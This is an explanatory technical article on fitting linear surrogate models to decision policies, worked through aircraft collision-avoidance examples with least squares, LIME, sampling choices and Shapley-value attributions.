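# Linear surrogate models for explaining policies: what feature weights say about a decision

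## Policies, surrogate models and a collision-avoidance example

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Some policies are simple, such as a thermostat's rule to heat below 19 degrees and otherwise stay off. The policies that steer ships, warn pilots or play video games are usually far larger. They are often tables or neural networks with many thousands of numbers, and reading those numbers one by one explains very little about how the policy behaves. A linear surrogate model is one way to explain such a policy. An analyst collects a large sample of the policy's decisions, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to them, and interprets the fitted weights as measures of how much each input matters.

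The demand for such explanations comes partly from regulators. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Engineers also want to check before deployment that a policy behaves as they intended, and a short list of weights is easier to check than a large table.

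### Policies, states and scores

A state is the list of quantities that describes the situation at one moment. For an aircraft near another, the state might include the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time left before they meet. A policy's inputs are the quantities it uses, and its actions are the options it chooses between. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the standard notation π(a | s) for the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in each state, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over several.

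Many policies assign a numerical score to every available action and then pick the action with the highest score. The scores also show how close the policy came to choosing another action. If climbing scores 0.90, the policy came much closer to descending when descending scores 0.89 than when it scores 0.20. An analyst can explain either the chosen action or the scores, and the two explanations may differ.

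### The linear surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the policy so that people can read it. It takes in features, which may be the policy's own inputs or quantities that the analyst computes from them, such as the size of an altitude difference without its sign. A linear surrogate combines n features into a single predicted output:

g(x) = b + w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ

The constant b is the prediction when every feature equals zero. Each weight is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed.

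People find this form readable because each feature has a single weight, which is the same in every state. If an altitude difference in metres has a weight of 0.02, ten more metres add 0.2 to the prediction, whatever the other features are. The sign of the weight shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction. Anyone can also redo the calculation by hand, as Qian and colleagues do for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. Their linear surrogate of a neural-network policy starts from a constant of 5.68. In one state, only four features differ from zero, and they add −3.71, 0.84, 0.54 and 3.41. The total is about 6.76, which rounds to 7, the index of the action the surrogate picks.

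The Ms. Pac-Man surrogate is hard to interpret because its 16 features come from an image-processing network and have no names. A weight of 0.272 on feature 13 means little to a player. In the game LunarLander, the equations make sense in physical terms because the features are quantities such as velocity, angle and leg contact. Having too many features also makes a model hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Lay readers may be comfortable with a small number of weighted features.

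An analyst must also specify which states a surrogate covers. To describe the policy's overall behaviour, the analyst fits a global surrogate to samples from all the states of interest. To explain one decision, the analyst fits a local surrogate, which either uses samples from around the state in question or gives more weight to samples close to it. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on medical treatment policies, likewise distinguishes global methods, which interpret overall behaviour, from local methods, which interpret decisions in individual states.

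Global and local surrogates of one policy can disagree without either being wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can be important globally but not near a particular case, or the reverse. A surrogate that matched the model everywhere would also match it locally, but for complex models it is still hard to find one simple enough to read.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Aircraft collision avoidance is a convenient test case because the policies are hard to interpret but have only a few inputs, all physical quantities. A collision-avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control, and is most active in the final minute before the aircraft would meet. It tracks the aircraft to avoid, called the intruder, and gives the pilot an advisory such as climb or descend.

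*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two generations of these systems. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airlines have used widely since the mid-1990s, runs on a large set of if-then rules. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and selects a manoeuvre if the projected miss distance and the time to closest approach are both below their thresholds. A person can read any one of the rules, but the rules interact, so a small change to one can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that engineers struggle to predict.

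The successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. In the version that issues vertical advisories, the state consists of the relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of how the state changes after each advisory, with random accelerations for the intruder and a random delay before the pilot responds. They also set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

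Dynamic programming then fills the table. It divides the state space into a finite grid and starts where the time to collision is zero and each state either is a collision or is not. It then moves back one time step. For every state and advisory, the model gives the probabilities of the possible next states, whose values the computer already has. The advisory's score in that state is the probability-weighted average of those values, minus any penalty for the advisory. The highest score becomes the state's value, and the computation keeps stepping back until it has covered the grid. Since each value assumes the best choices from that moment on, a score accounts for the rest of the encounter.

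In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state, interpolates between grid points, and picks the advisory with the highest score. (Katz and colleagues also describe the entries as costs, which flips the sign, so the system picks the lowest.) Because sensors are imperfect, the system actually looks up scores for a set of possible states and averages them, weighted by each state's probability. It also adjusts the averages for factors outside the table, for example to hold back descend advisories at low altitude.

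The procedure is clear, but the policy it produces is opaque, most obviously because of its size. A hypothetical grid with 30 values for each of the four continuous quantities, five possible previous advisories and five possible actions would hold about 20 million scores. Analysts usually look at slices instead, fixing all but two of the quantities and colouring the resulting plane by the best advisory.

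Katz and colleagues show slices for a simplified three-action version, and these contain shapes that few people would guess. Just before a collision, a notch appears where the best action is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would still prevent the impact. If both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, a second notch appears at longer times, where it is better to wait until it becomes clear which aircraft will end up above the other. The slice looks different if the own aircraft is already climbing, and no single picture covers all five quantities. Researchers have also trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. These networks are even harder to read than the table, because a number inside a network doesn't belong to one state and one advisory as a table entry does.

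### The simple head-on policy

A surrogate is easier to judge when the policy's true rule is known, as it is for the collision-avoidance policy in *Policy Validation*, chapter 14 of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray (2022). An intruder aircraft approaches head on at a constant horizontal closing speed. The state has four variables: the own aircraft's altitude h relative to the intruder, in metres; its vertical rate; the previous advisory; and the time t to potential collision, in seconds. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a companion page to the textbook, lists the three actions: no advisory, a descent at 5 m/s and a climb at 5 m/s. A collision occurs if the intruder is within 50 m when t reaches zero.

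For this problem the textbook compares an optimal policy, which comes from dynamic programming, with a simple one that reads only h and t:

- If h lies between −50 m and 50 m and t is under 30 s, climb when h is positive and descend when h is negative.
- In every other state, give no advisory.

When the two aircraft are at exactly the same altitude (h = 0), the textbook's rule also gives a descent if t is under 30 s. A designer can change both thresholds from their default values. In effect, the policy waits until the aircraft are close to meeting. If they are then too close in altitude, it makes the own aircraft climb if it is above the other and descend if it is below.

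A regression needs numbers, so the running example codes the advisories as +1 for climb, 0 for no advisory and −1 for descend. The analyst chooses this coding; it does not come from the textbook.

| h (m) | t (s) | Advisory | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | climb | +1 |
| −30 | 20 | descend | −1 |
| 30 | 35 | none | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | none | 0 |

The choice is reasonable because the three actions have a natural order, with "no advisory" falling between climbing and descending. Many sets of actions have no such order. In the game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, action 7 is not a compromise between actions 6 and 8. When Qian and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to the index number of the action, the reward it earned in play fell to essentially zero.

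The simple policy also shows how local and global surrogates differ. It advises a climb at h = 30, t = 20 and at every state within 10 m and 5 s of it, so a local surrogate fitted only to those states is the constant +1, with zero weight on both features. A global surrogate fitted to states spread evenly over altitudes from −100 to 100 m and times from 0 to 40 s gives h a positive weight, because the climbs all occur above the intruder and the descents at or below it. Both results are correct, since small changes to h or t do not alter the advisory near that one state, but the advisory code tends to rise with h across the whole range.

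The simple policy is poor at preventing collisions. In the textbook's simulations of 10,000 encounters, the optimal policy was much safer, with only three collisions, although the two gave advisories about equally often. The simple policy does worse partly because it ignores vertical rate.

### Where the method came from

Surrogate models predate efforts to explain machine learning. Engineers build them as fast approximations of slow simulations, so that they can try many designs on the surrogate and run the full simulation only for the promising ones. According to Katz and colleagues, surrogate modelling made it efficient to tune the penalties in ACAS X that balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Linear regression and the practice of interpreting its coefficients come from statistics. A surrogate used for explanation is fitted to data from another model, and it has to be easy to interpret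 as well as quick to run.

The best-known version for single predictions is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on variations of one input. One of their examples shows why the weights are useful. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right on 94% of held-out test posts. The weights for one post showed that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject, a problem the accuracy figure had not revealed. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

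Policies raised a further difficulty, because a policy's actions determine which states come next. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) present *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* as the first work to extend imitation by a readable model to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. They used one tree per action to imitate a neural network's scores on two standard control tasks and the game Flappy Bird. Each tree splits the states into regions and has a separate linear model for each region, so a reader can explain any predicted score by the weights of a single linear model.

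*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applied linear model trees to a policy that docks an autonomous surface vessel through five control inputs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have since let the boundaries between regions depend on several features at once, because one slanted boundary can replace many that each split on a single feature. SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao, instead uses a single linear regression model for the whole policy and handles policies with two actions. Qian and colleagues, who set out to extend SILVER to more actions, compared linear regression with logistic regression and decision trees, and found linear regression the weakest of the three in most settings.

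Explanation is now also taught as part of validation, the work of checking that a system behaves as its designers intend. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, was developed alongside a course on safety-critical systems. Kochenderfer called the course the first of its kind at Stanford in an interview with the university (2025). Penguin Random House's description of the book lists explainability alongside runtime monitoring and reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can get into. The preprint came out in 2025, and that July the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) demonstrated some of the book's algorithms on two aircraft on a collision course. The bookseller Schweitzer's entry for *Algorithms for Validation* gives the MIT Press hardback's publication date as about 10 November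 2026.

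## Fitting a linear model to a policy's decisions

An analyst needs very little access to a policy to fit a linear surrogate to it. It is enough to present the policy with a state and record its response. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a set of states.
2. Query the policy in each state, and record the action along with any scores or probabilities.
3. Choose the output to predict, such as a score, an action's probability or a 0-or-1 code for an action.
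4. Choose the features.
5. Decide how much each sample counts.
6. Solve for the constant and the weights.
7. Compare the surrogate's predictions with the policy's outputs in states left out of the fit.

Numerical inputs such as the relative altitude h can serve as features unchanged. The previous advisory is a category, so the analyst picks one option as the reference and adds a 0-or-1 feature for each of the others. If "no advisory" is the reference, the weight on "previous advisory was climb" is the change in the prediction compared with a state that had no previous advisory. Sometimes a feature computed from an input works better than the input itself. For the simple head-on policy, the absolute value of h, unlike h itself, helps to predict whether there is an advisory.

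When the data come from simulated encounters, neighbouring states can be almost identical, as in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, where the collision problem advances one second at a time. If the analyst fits the surrogate to some of these states and tests it on others, the surrogate will look better than it is. Holding out whole encounters avoids this.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose the sample contains m states. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j in state i, and yᵢ the policy's output there. Let uᵢ be the sample weight, which sets how much state i counts and has nothing to do with the feature weights w. Weighted least squares picks the constant b and the feature weights that minimise

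Σᵢ uᵢ · (yᵢ − b − w₁·xᵢ₁ − … − wₙ·xᵢₙ)²

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it makes one large error cost more than several small ones. To write the solution, put the features in a matrix X with one row per state and an extra column of ones for the constant. Put the sample weights on the diagonal of a matrix U, and b and the feature weights in a vector β. At the minimum every derivative is zero, which gives XᵀU(y − Xβ) = 0, and so

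β = (XᵀUX)⁻¹ XᵀUy

The inverse exists only if no column of X is a linear combination of the others, and it becomes unstable when features are strongly correlated.

With a single feature the formula reduces to something an analyst can work out by hand:

w = covariance of x and y ÷ variance of x

b = mean of y − w · mean of x

The same ratio gives each weight in a larger model, provided that the features are uncorrelated with each other in the sample.

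As an example using the simple policy, we draw h uniformly from −50 to 50 m and, independently, t uniformly from 0 to 40 s. Every altitude in this region is within the policy's 50 m threshold, so the policy gives an advisory whenever t is under 30 s, which happens with probability 3/4. We code the output as 1 for any advisory and 0 for none.

The variance of a uniform variable is its width squared divided by 12, so the variance of t is 1,600/12, or 133.3. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means. States with an advisory have an average t of 15 and make up 0.75 of the sample, so the mean of the product is 11.25. The product of the means is 20 × 0.75 = 15. The covariance is therefore −3.75, and the weight on t is −3.75/133.3 = −0.0281 per second. The constant is 0.75 + 0.028125 × 20 = 1.3125. The weight on h is zero because altitude does not affect whether the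 policy gives an advisory in this region.

The fitted line falls from 1.31 at t = 0 to 0.19 at t = 40 and passes one half at 28.9 s, while the policy's output drops from 1 to 0 at 30 s. R² is the share of the output's variance that the surrogate reproduces. It equals the squared weight times the variance of t, divided by the variance of the output, which gives 0.1055/0.1875, or 0.56. More data would not raise R², because a straight line cannot match the policy's abrupt drop.

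These values assume an unlimited sample. With 1,000 random states, the weight on t has a standard error of about 0.0008, and with 100 states, about 0.0024. The policy is deterministic, so all of this noise comes from which states were drawn. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME explanations. An analyst can measure this noise by repeating the fit on fresh draws or, in a problem with two inputs, avoid it by using a fine, regular grid.

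### Ridge and lasso penalties

Both penalties add a term to the objective that grows with the size of the weights. Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Centring the features and the output on their means removes the constant, and the solution becomes (XᵀUX + λI)⁻¹XᵀUy, where I is the identity matrix. This inverse exists for any λ above zero, even when two features are exact copies. The lasso adds λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) instead. It generally has no closed-form solution, but it can set weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer for a person to read.

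The difference shows up when we fit whether the simple policy advises a climb, which depends on both inputs. We first divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats metres and seconds alike, and scale the sample weights to add up to 1. Ordinary least squares then gives h a weight of 0.32 and t a weight of −0.16. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 halves both. A lasso penalty with λ = 0.4 moves each weight 0.2 closer to zero, stopping if it reaches zero, which leaves 0.12 for h and 0 for t. A reader of the lasso surrogate could easily conclude that the policy ignores time, although the policy never advises a climb at 30 s or more. A zero weight from the lasso means only that the feature improved the fit too little to justify its penalty.

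### LIME as an algorithm

LIME applies weighted least squares to one prediction at a time. It begins by describing the case in terms that a person can follow. A text becomes a string of ones, one for each word it contains, and an image becomes a string of ones for patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Switching a one to zero removes the word or greys out the patch. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

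L(f, g, kₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, the kernel kₓ defines "near", and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In their version g is linear and L is the weighted squared error from the previous section. Ω is zero for up to K non-zero weights and infinite for more. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Make N variations of the case. For each one, pick at random how many of its components to keep, and then which ones.
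2. Convert each variation back into a real input, such as a text with words missing, and record the output of f.
3. Give each variation z the sample weight kₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.
4. Use the lasso to select K features.
5. Refit those K features by weighted least squares, without the lasso penalty, and report the weights.

A variation at distance σ from the case gets a sample weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.018, so σ largely determines which samples affect the fit. The lasso approximates the best K features, because finding them exactly is intractable. In a shorter 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues allow forward selection or another method instead. Refitting removes the lasso's shrinkage from the reported weights.

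The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of variations and the speed of f, not on the size of the original dataset. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 variations. Explaining each prediction of an image classifier took around ten minutes. They also point out that a given set of features can't explain every behaviour. For example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The analyst can measure how well the linear model fits the variations and show that figure next to the weights.

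Removing an altitude has no clear meaning, so states made of physical quantities have to be varied in a different way. LIME's software for tabular data draws new values for each feature separately, from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation. This ignores any relation between features, so in LunarLander it could produce a craft high above the surface with a leg touching the ground. The policy will still return an action for this impossible state, and that action will influence the linear model's weights.

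### Which states to sample

Running the policy and recording the states it visits avoids impossible states. Qian and colleagues do this in *ReShap*, with 1,000 episodes per game. Each sample is then a decision the policy actually made, and common situations count for more than rare ones. But a policy may choose the same action in almost every state it visits. In Ms. Pac-Man, the recorded play of one of their three trained policies contained a single action, and the contributions they computed for its features were negligible. Least squares would give every feature a weight of zero on such data, because an output that never varies has no covariance with any feature. The policy might still depend on its inputs, since it could act differently in states it didn't reach.

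Random states avoid this problem but use up samples on situations that never arise, and can miss the ones that only skilled behaviour leads to. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compared surrogates of a heated fluid that a policy was learning to control. The fluid starts with four circulating cells, and a good policy brings it to two. A surrogate trained on random actions couldn't predict the two-cell states because its data contained so few of them. A surrogate trained on data from the improving policy could predict them but was less accurate in the initial four-cell states.

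Mixing the sources is a reasonable compromise. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compared ways of gathering data to imitate slow simulators. A mixture of samples from random agents, expert agents and agents trained to explore scored best in tests across all the datasets. The surrogates in these two studies imitate an environment, not a policy, so the results don't show which sampling method gives the most useful feature weights. But both kinds of surrogate have the same coverage problem, because each is fitted only to the states in its data.

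Rare actions often matter most. If a collision-avoidance policy gives an advisory in 1% of the states it visits, a sample of 1,000 visited states will contain about ten advisories. An analyst can draw extra states where the policy gives an advisory, then weight the samples to correct for the excess. *Policy Validation* describes the general technique, importance sampling, for estimating the probability of a collision. Each sample gets the weight P/P′, where P is its probability under the distribution of interest and P′ is its probability under the distribution used for sampling. P′ must be positive wherever P is. In the textbook's example, drawing more of the dangerous starting states produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from direct sampling with the same number of samples.

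The correction changes the result even in the small example. Suppose half the sampled states have an advisory, instead of the true 75%. Without correction, the weight on t in the "any advisory" fit becomes −0.0353. Sample weights of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for states with an advisory and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the rest bring it back to −0.0281. The uncorrected figure is also a valid least-squares answer, but it is the answer for a set of encounters in which advisories are less common.

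Another approach focuses on states where the policy is close to switching from one action to another. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that queries should be concentrated near these boundaries because they help reconstruct the policy only there. This helps locate the 30-second threshold, but it is less useful for interpreting weights, because a line fitted to a narrow band around a step is steep. If t were drawn only from 25 to 35 s, the weight on t would be −0.15 per second, more than five times the earlier value.

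Boundary sampling can also leave very little data. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compute how much each feature contributes to the policy's output in every visited state. They group the states by these contributions into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they find a state about equally far from both centres and query the policy for its action there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs, so they fit the linear surrogate's 16 weights and constant to 36 states.

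### What the surrogate predicts

The quickest way to prepare actions for least squares is to number them and predict the number, but the fitted weights then depend on the numbering, even when the policy stays the same. If no advisory, descend and climb are numbered 0, 1 and 2, fitting the simple policy in the region used above gives h a weight of 0.01125 per metre and t a weight of −0.0422 per second. Swapping the numbers for descend and climb reverses the sign of the weight on h. With the running example's signed code, from −1 for descend to +1 for climb, the weight on h is 0.0225, twice its value under the first numbering, and the weight on t is zero.

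Turning the prediction back into an action requires another arbitrary choice, which is how to round it. Qian and Zhao round down, so a prediction of 6.37 means action 6. Under that rule, the 6.76 from the Ms. Pac-Man surrogate in *ReShap* would also mean action 6, whereas rounding to the nearest integer would give action 7.

Fitting a separate surrogate for each action avoids having to put the actions in order. Each surrogate's target is 1 where the policy chooses that action and 0 elsewhere. LIME also treats classes one at a time. For the simple policy, the climb surrogate has weights of 0.01125 on h and −0.0141 on t, and the descend surrogate has weights of −0.01125 and −0.0141. Because the least-squares solution is linear in y, these fits can be added and subtracted. Climb minus descend gives the signed code's weights, 0.0225 on h and 0 on t, and climb plus descend gives the weights for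 "any advisory", 0 on h and −0.0281 on t.

An indicator compares one action with all the others combined, which can make its weights hard to interpret. In the climb fit, the negative weight on t comes entirely from the choice between climbing and doing nothing. Time does not affect the choice between climbing and descending, but the fit does not show this.

A linear fit to an indicator can also give predictions below 0 or above 1, such as the 1.31 at t = 0. The logit of a probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), can take any value. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If a stochastic policy's probabilities are available, the analyst can compute their logits and fit them by least squares. If only the chosen actions are available, logistic regression estimates the logit as a linear function of the features. Lecture slides by Lee (2022) note that logistic regression has no closed-form solution,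 so a computer has to search for the weights step by step. For a deterministic policy, the search may not converge. The simple policy always gives an advisory below 30 s and never above it in this region, so a steeper curve always fits better, and the weight on t grows without limit unless the fit includes a penalty on large weights.

### Contrasts between two actions

The remaining option is to predict the difference between two actions' scores, such as the score for climb minus the score for descend. A positive weight means that raising the feature favours climbing over descending, and a negative weight means the opposite. This works even when the actions have no natural order, and it makes the alternative explicit. A pilot who wants to know why the system advised a climb usually has an alternative in mind, and the inputs that favour a climb over a descent may differ from those that favour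 a climb over no advisory.

Subtracting one action's score from the other's also removes whatever affects both equally. Suppose climb scores 0.90 and descend 0.70 in one state, and climb scores 0.50 and descend 0.30 in another where a collision is much closer. A surrogate fitted to the climb score alone would give a large weight to whichever input caused the drop of 0.40. But that input does not affect the choice between the two manoeuvres, because climb leads by 0.20 in both states.

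When a policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. In an example from Qian and Zhao, a logistic surrogate gives actions 5 to 8 scores of about −8.93, 26.12, −33.03 and 16.12. The gap of 10 between actions 6 and 8 means that the surrogate gives action 6 about 22,000 times the probability of action 8.

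Each pair of actions has its own list of weights. Three actions have only three pairs, but RoadRunner's 18 actions have 153, which is too many lists to read. An analyst can limit the work by comparing the chosen action with the action ranked second, or by picking the pairs that matter for safety. A contrast between two actions can also be irrelevant in states where the policy strongly prefers a third.

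### How the question changes the ranking

The simple policy has no scores to subtract, so the nearest equivalent is to keep only the states where it climbs or descends and code those actions as +1 and −1. In the region used above, these are all the states with t under 30 s. The covariance of h with this output is the average absolute value of h, which is 25 m, and the variance of h is 10,000/12, or 833.3, so the weight on h is 25/833.3 = 0.03 per metre. The weight on t is zero because climbs and descents are equally common at every time. The output has a variance of 1, so R² is 0.03² × 833.3 = 0.75.

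The signed code uses all the states, including the quarter where the output is 0, so the covariance with h drops to 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 and the weight on h drops to 0.0225. The output's variance is now 0.75, which gives an R² of 0.56. The weight on t is again zero, because at each value of t the climbs above the intruder cancel the descents below it.

| Question put to the policy | Weight on h, per metre | Weight on t, per second | R² |
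|---|---|---|---|
| Signed code: climb +1, none 0, descend −1 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Is any advisory given? | 0 | −0.0281 | 0.56 |
| Is the advisory a climb? | 0.01125 | −0.0141 | 0.56 |
| Action number: none 0, descend 1, climb 2 | 0.01125 | −0.0422 | 0.56 |
| Which direction, given an advisory? | 0.03 | 0 | 0.75 |

Weights per metre and per second are not comparable, so to rank the inputs fairly we multiply each weight by its input's range, which is 100 m for h and 40 s for t. For the climb question, h can move the prediction by 1.125 and t by about 0.56, so altitude comes first. For the action number, t comes first because it can move the prediction by about 1.69. Only one input counts in each of the other rows, h in two of them and t in the third. R² is the same for the first four rows, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

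The policy gives no advisory until t drops below 30 s, and the sign of h then determines the advisory's direction. An analyst can recover both parts of this rule by modeling them separately. The signed code is the most natural way to put the policy into a single regression, but someone who saw only its row would conclude that time is irrelevant. The signed code's weight of 0.0225 combines both parts, since it is the direction weight of 0.03 multiplied by the 75% of states in which the policy gives an advisory.

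## What a weight measures: sensitivity, importance and contribution

A fitted weight can be used to measure three different things about a feature. The weight itself is the feature's sensitivity, or the change in the prediction per unit of the feature. Multiplying the weight by the feature's standard deviation gives a measure of the feature's importance, or the effect of its typical variation. Multiplying the weight by the difference between an observed value and a baseline gives the feature's contribution to one prediction. People often call all three "importance", but a feature can rank first by one measure and last by another.

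The simple head-on policy shows the difference. The features are now t and d, where d is the absolute value of h, and the output is again 1 for any advisory and 0 for none. Suppose d is uniform from 0 to 200 m and t is independently uniform from 0 to 40 s. The altitude condition (d at most 50 m) then holds with probability 0.25, the time condition (t under 30 s) with probability 0.75, and both with probability 0.1875.

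In states with an advisory the average d is 25 m, compared with 100 m overall. The covariance is therefore 0.1875 × (25 − 100) = −14.06, and dividing by the variance of d, 3,333, gives a weight of −0.00422 per metre. The same calculation for t gives −0.00703 per second. The surrogate is

predicted output = 0.75 − 0.00422·d − 0.00703·t

and its R² is 0.43.

### Sensitivity depends on the units

The weight on t is the larger of the two only because of the units. Measuring d in kilometres would make its weight −4.22, and measuring t in minutes would make its weight −0.42. Neither change would affect any prediction.

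Sensitivity is the right quantity for a question about a specific change. If the altitude difference grows by 10 m and the time stays the same, the surrogate's prediction falls by 0.042 from any starting state. The effect on the policy depends on the state. At 20 m and 10 s, another 10 m makes no difference, because the advisory stays on until the aircraft are more than 50 m apart. At 45 m and 10 s, the same change cancels the advisory. At 35 s, there is no advisory, so the change has no effect. The weight combines all these cases into one number, which matches the policy's behavior in few individual states.

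### Importance depends on the sample

Standardising the weights removes the units. The standard deviation of d is 57.7 m and that of t is 11.5 s, so the standardised weights are −0.244 and −0.081. A typical variation in altitude moves the prediction three times as far as a typical variation in time, which reverses the order of the raw weights.

For a linear function of independent features, the squares of the standardised weights add up to the variance of the prediction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that statisticians have long divided a regression's R² among its variables in a similar way. Here the squares are 0.0593 for altitude (d) and 0.0066 for time (t), and the policy's output has a variance of 0.1523. Altitude therefore accounts for 39% of the variance and time for 4%, and the surrogate leaves the other 57% unexplained.

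Another approach is to drop a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. For a linear model, *Feature Importance* (2023) gives this loss as the squared weight times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. When the features are independent, that part is the whole variance, so the loss equals the squared standardised weight. By this measure, altitude is nine times as important as time, although its standardised weight is only three times as large. Both ratios are correct, but an analyst who reports one has to specify whether it compares effects or variances.

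The standard deviation is a property of the sample, not of the policy. This matters most for rare conditions. Suppose a surrogate gives the feature "previous advisory was climb" a weight of 0.5, and the feature equals 1 in only 1% of the states. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its standardised weight is only 0.05. The feature explains little of the variation across the sample, but it moves the prediction by half the full scale whenever it is present, which may matter more to a safety engineer.

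### Contribution depends on a baseline

Now take one decision. The aircraft are 20 m apart in altitude, 10 s remain, and the policy gives an advisory. With the average state as the baseline, each feature's contribution is

w · (x − mean of x)

Altitude contributes −0.00422 × (20 − 100) = +0.34, and time contributes −0.00703 × (10 − 20) = +0.07. Both contributions are positive because the aircraft are closer together than average in altitude and in time. Adding them to the average output of 0.19 gives the surrogate's prediction for this state, 0.60.

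A feature with a large weight can still contribute nothing. If 20 s remained instead of 10, time would contribute zero, even with a weight ten times larger, because 20 s is the average.

A feature's contributions, measured from the mean, cancel out across the sample, so their average is zero however important the feature is. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) prove a similar result for nonlinear policies: a feature's contributions to an action's probability average zero over the states the policy visits. Squaring the contributions before averaging avoids the cancellation. In a linear model, the average squared contribution equals the square of the standardised weight, or w² times the feature's variance.

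Some analysts multiply the weight by the value itself. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* calculates the importance of feature f as

a_f · x_f ÷ Σⱼ |aⱼ · xⱼ|

where a_f is the feature's weight and x_f its value. Dividing by the sum turns the products into shares. The formula doesn't mention a baseline, but it has one, which is zero for every feature. In the collision example, the products are −0.00422 × 20 = −0.08 and −0.00703 × 10 = −0.07, and the shares are −55% and −45%. Both inputs appear to oppose the advisory that the policy gave.

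The arithmetic is right, but it uses a strange baseline. A state with d = 0 and t = 0 is a collision happening now, and the surrogate's prediction there is 0.75, its highest anywhere in the region. Compared with that, any separation in altitude or time makes an advisory less likely. Zero is a more sensible baseline for some of the docking inputs, since a vessel with zero distance to go and zero velocity is at its berth.

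A zero baseline also depends on where a scale starts. Suppose the analyst replaces t with the time elapsed since t was 40 s. The weight becomes +0.00703 and the value becomes 30, so the product changes from −0.07 to +0.21, although the policy, the state and the predictions do not change. The contribution measured from the mean is still 0.00703 × (30 − 20) = +0.07.

### The Shapley value

The formula w·(x − mean) also follows from a rule in game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let v(S) be the amount that a group of players S achieves without the others. Suppose the players join one at a time, and record how much v changes when player j joins. The Shapley value of j is the average of that change over every possible order of joining:

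φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the total number of players, |S| is the number of players in group S, and the sum covers every group that leaves out j. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, and no party has one alone. If the parties join a group one at a time, each party turns a losing group into a winning one in a third of the possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has far fewer seats than the others.

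Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the full group's payoff minus the payoff with no players. Players who always make the same difference receive the same value, and a player who never makes a difference receives zero. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two games.

To explain a model's output, the analyst treats the features as players. The value v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, calculated by averaging the model's output over the unknown features. When no features are known, v is the average output, which serves as the baseline.

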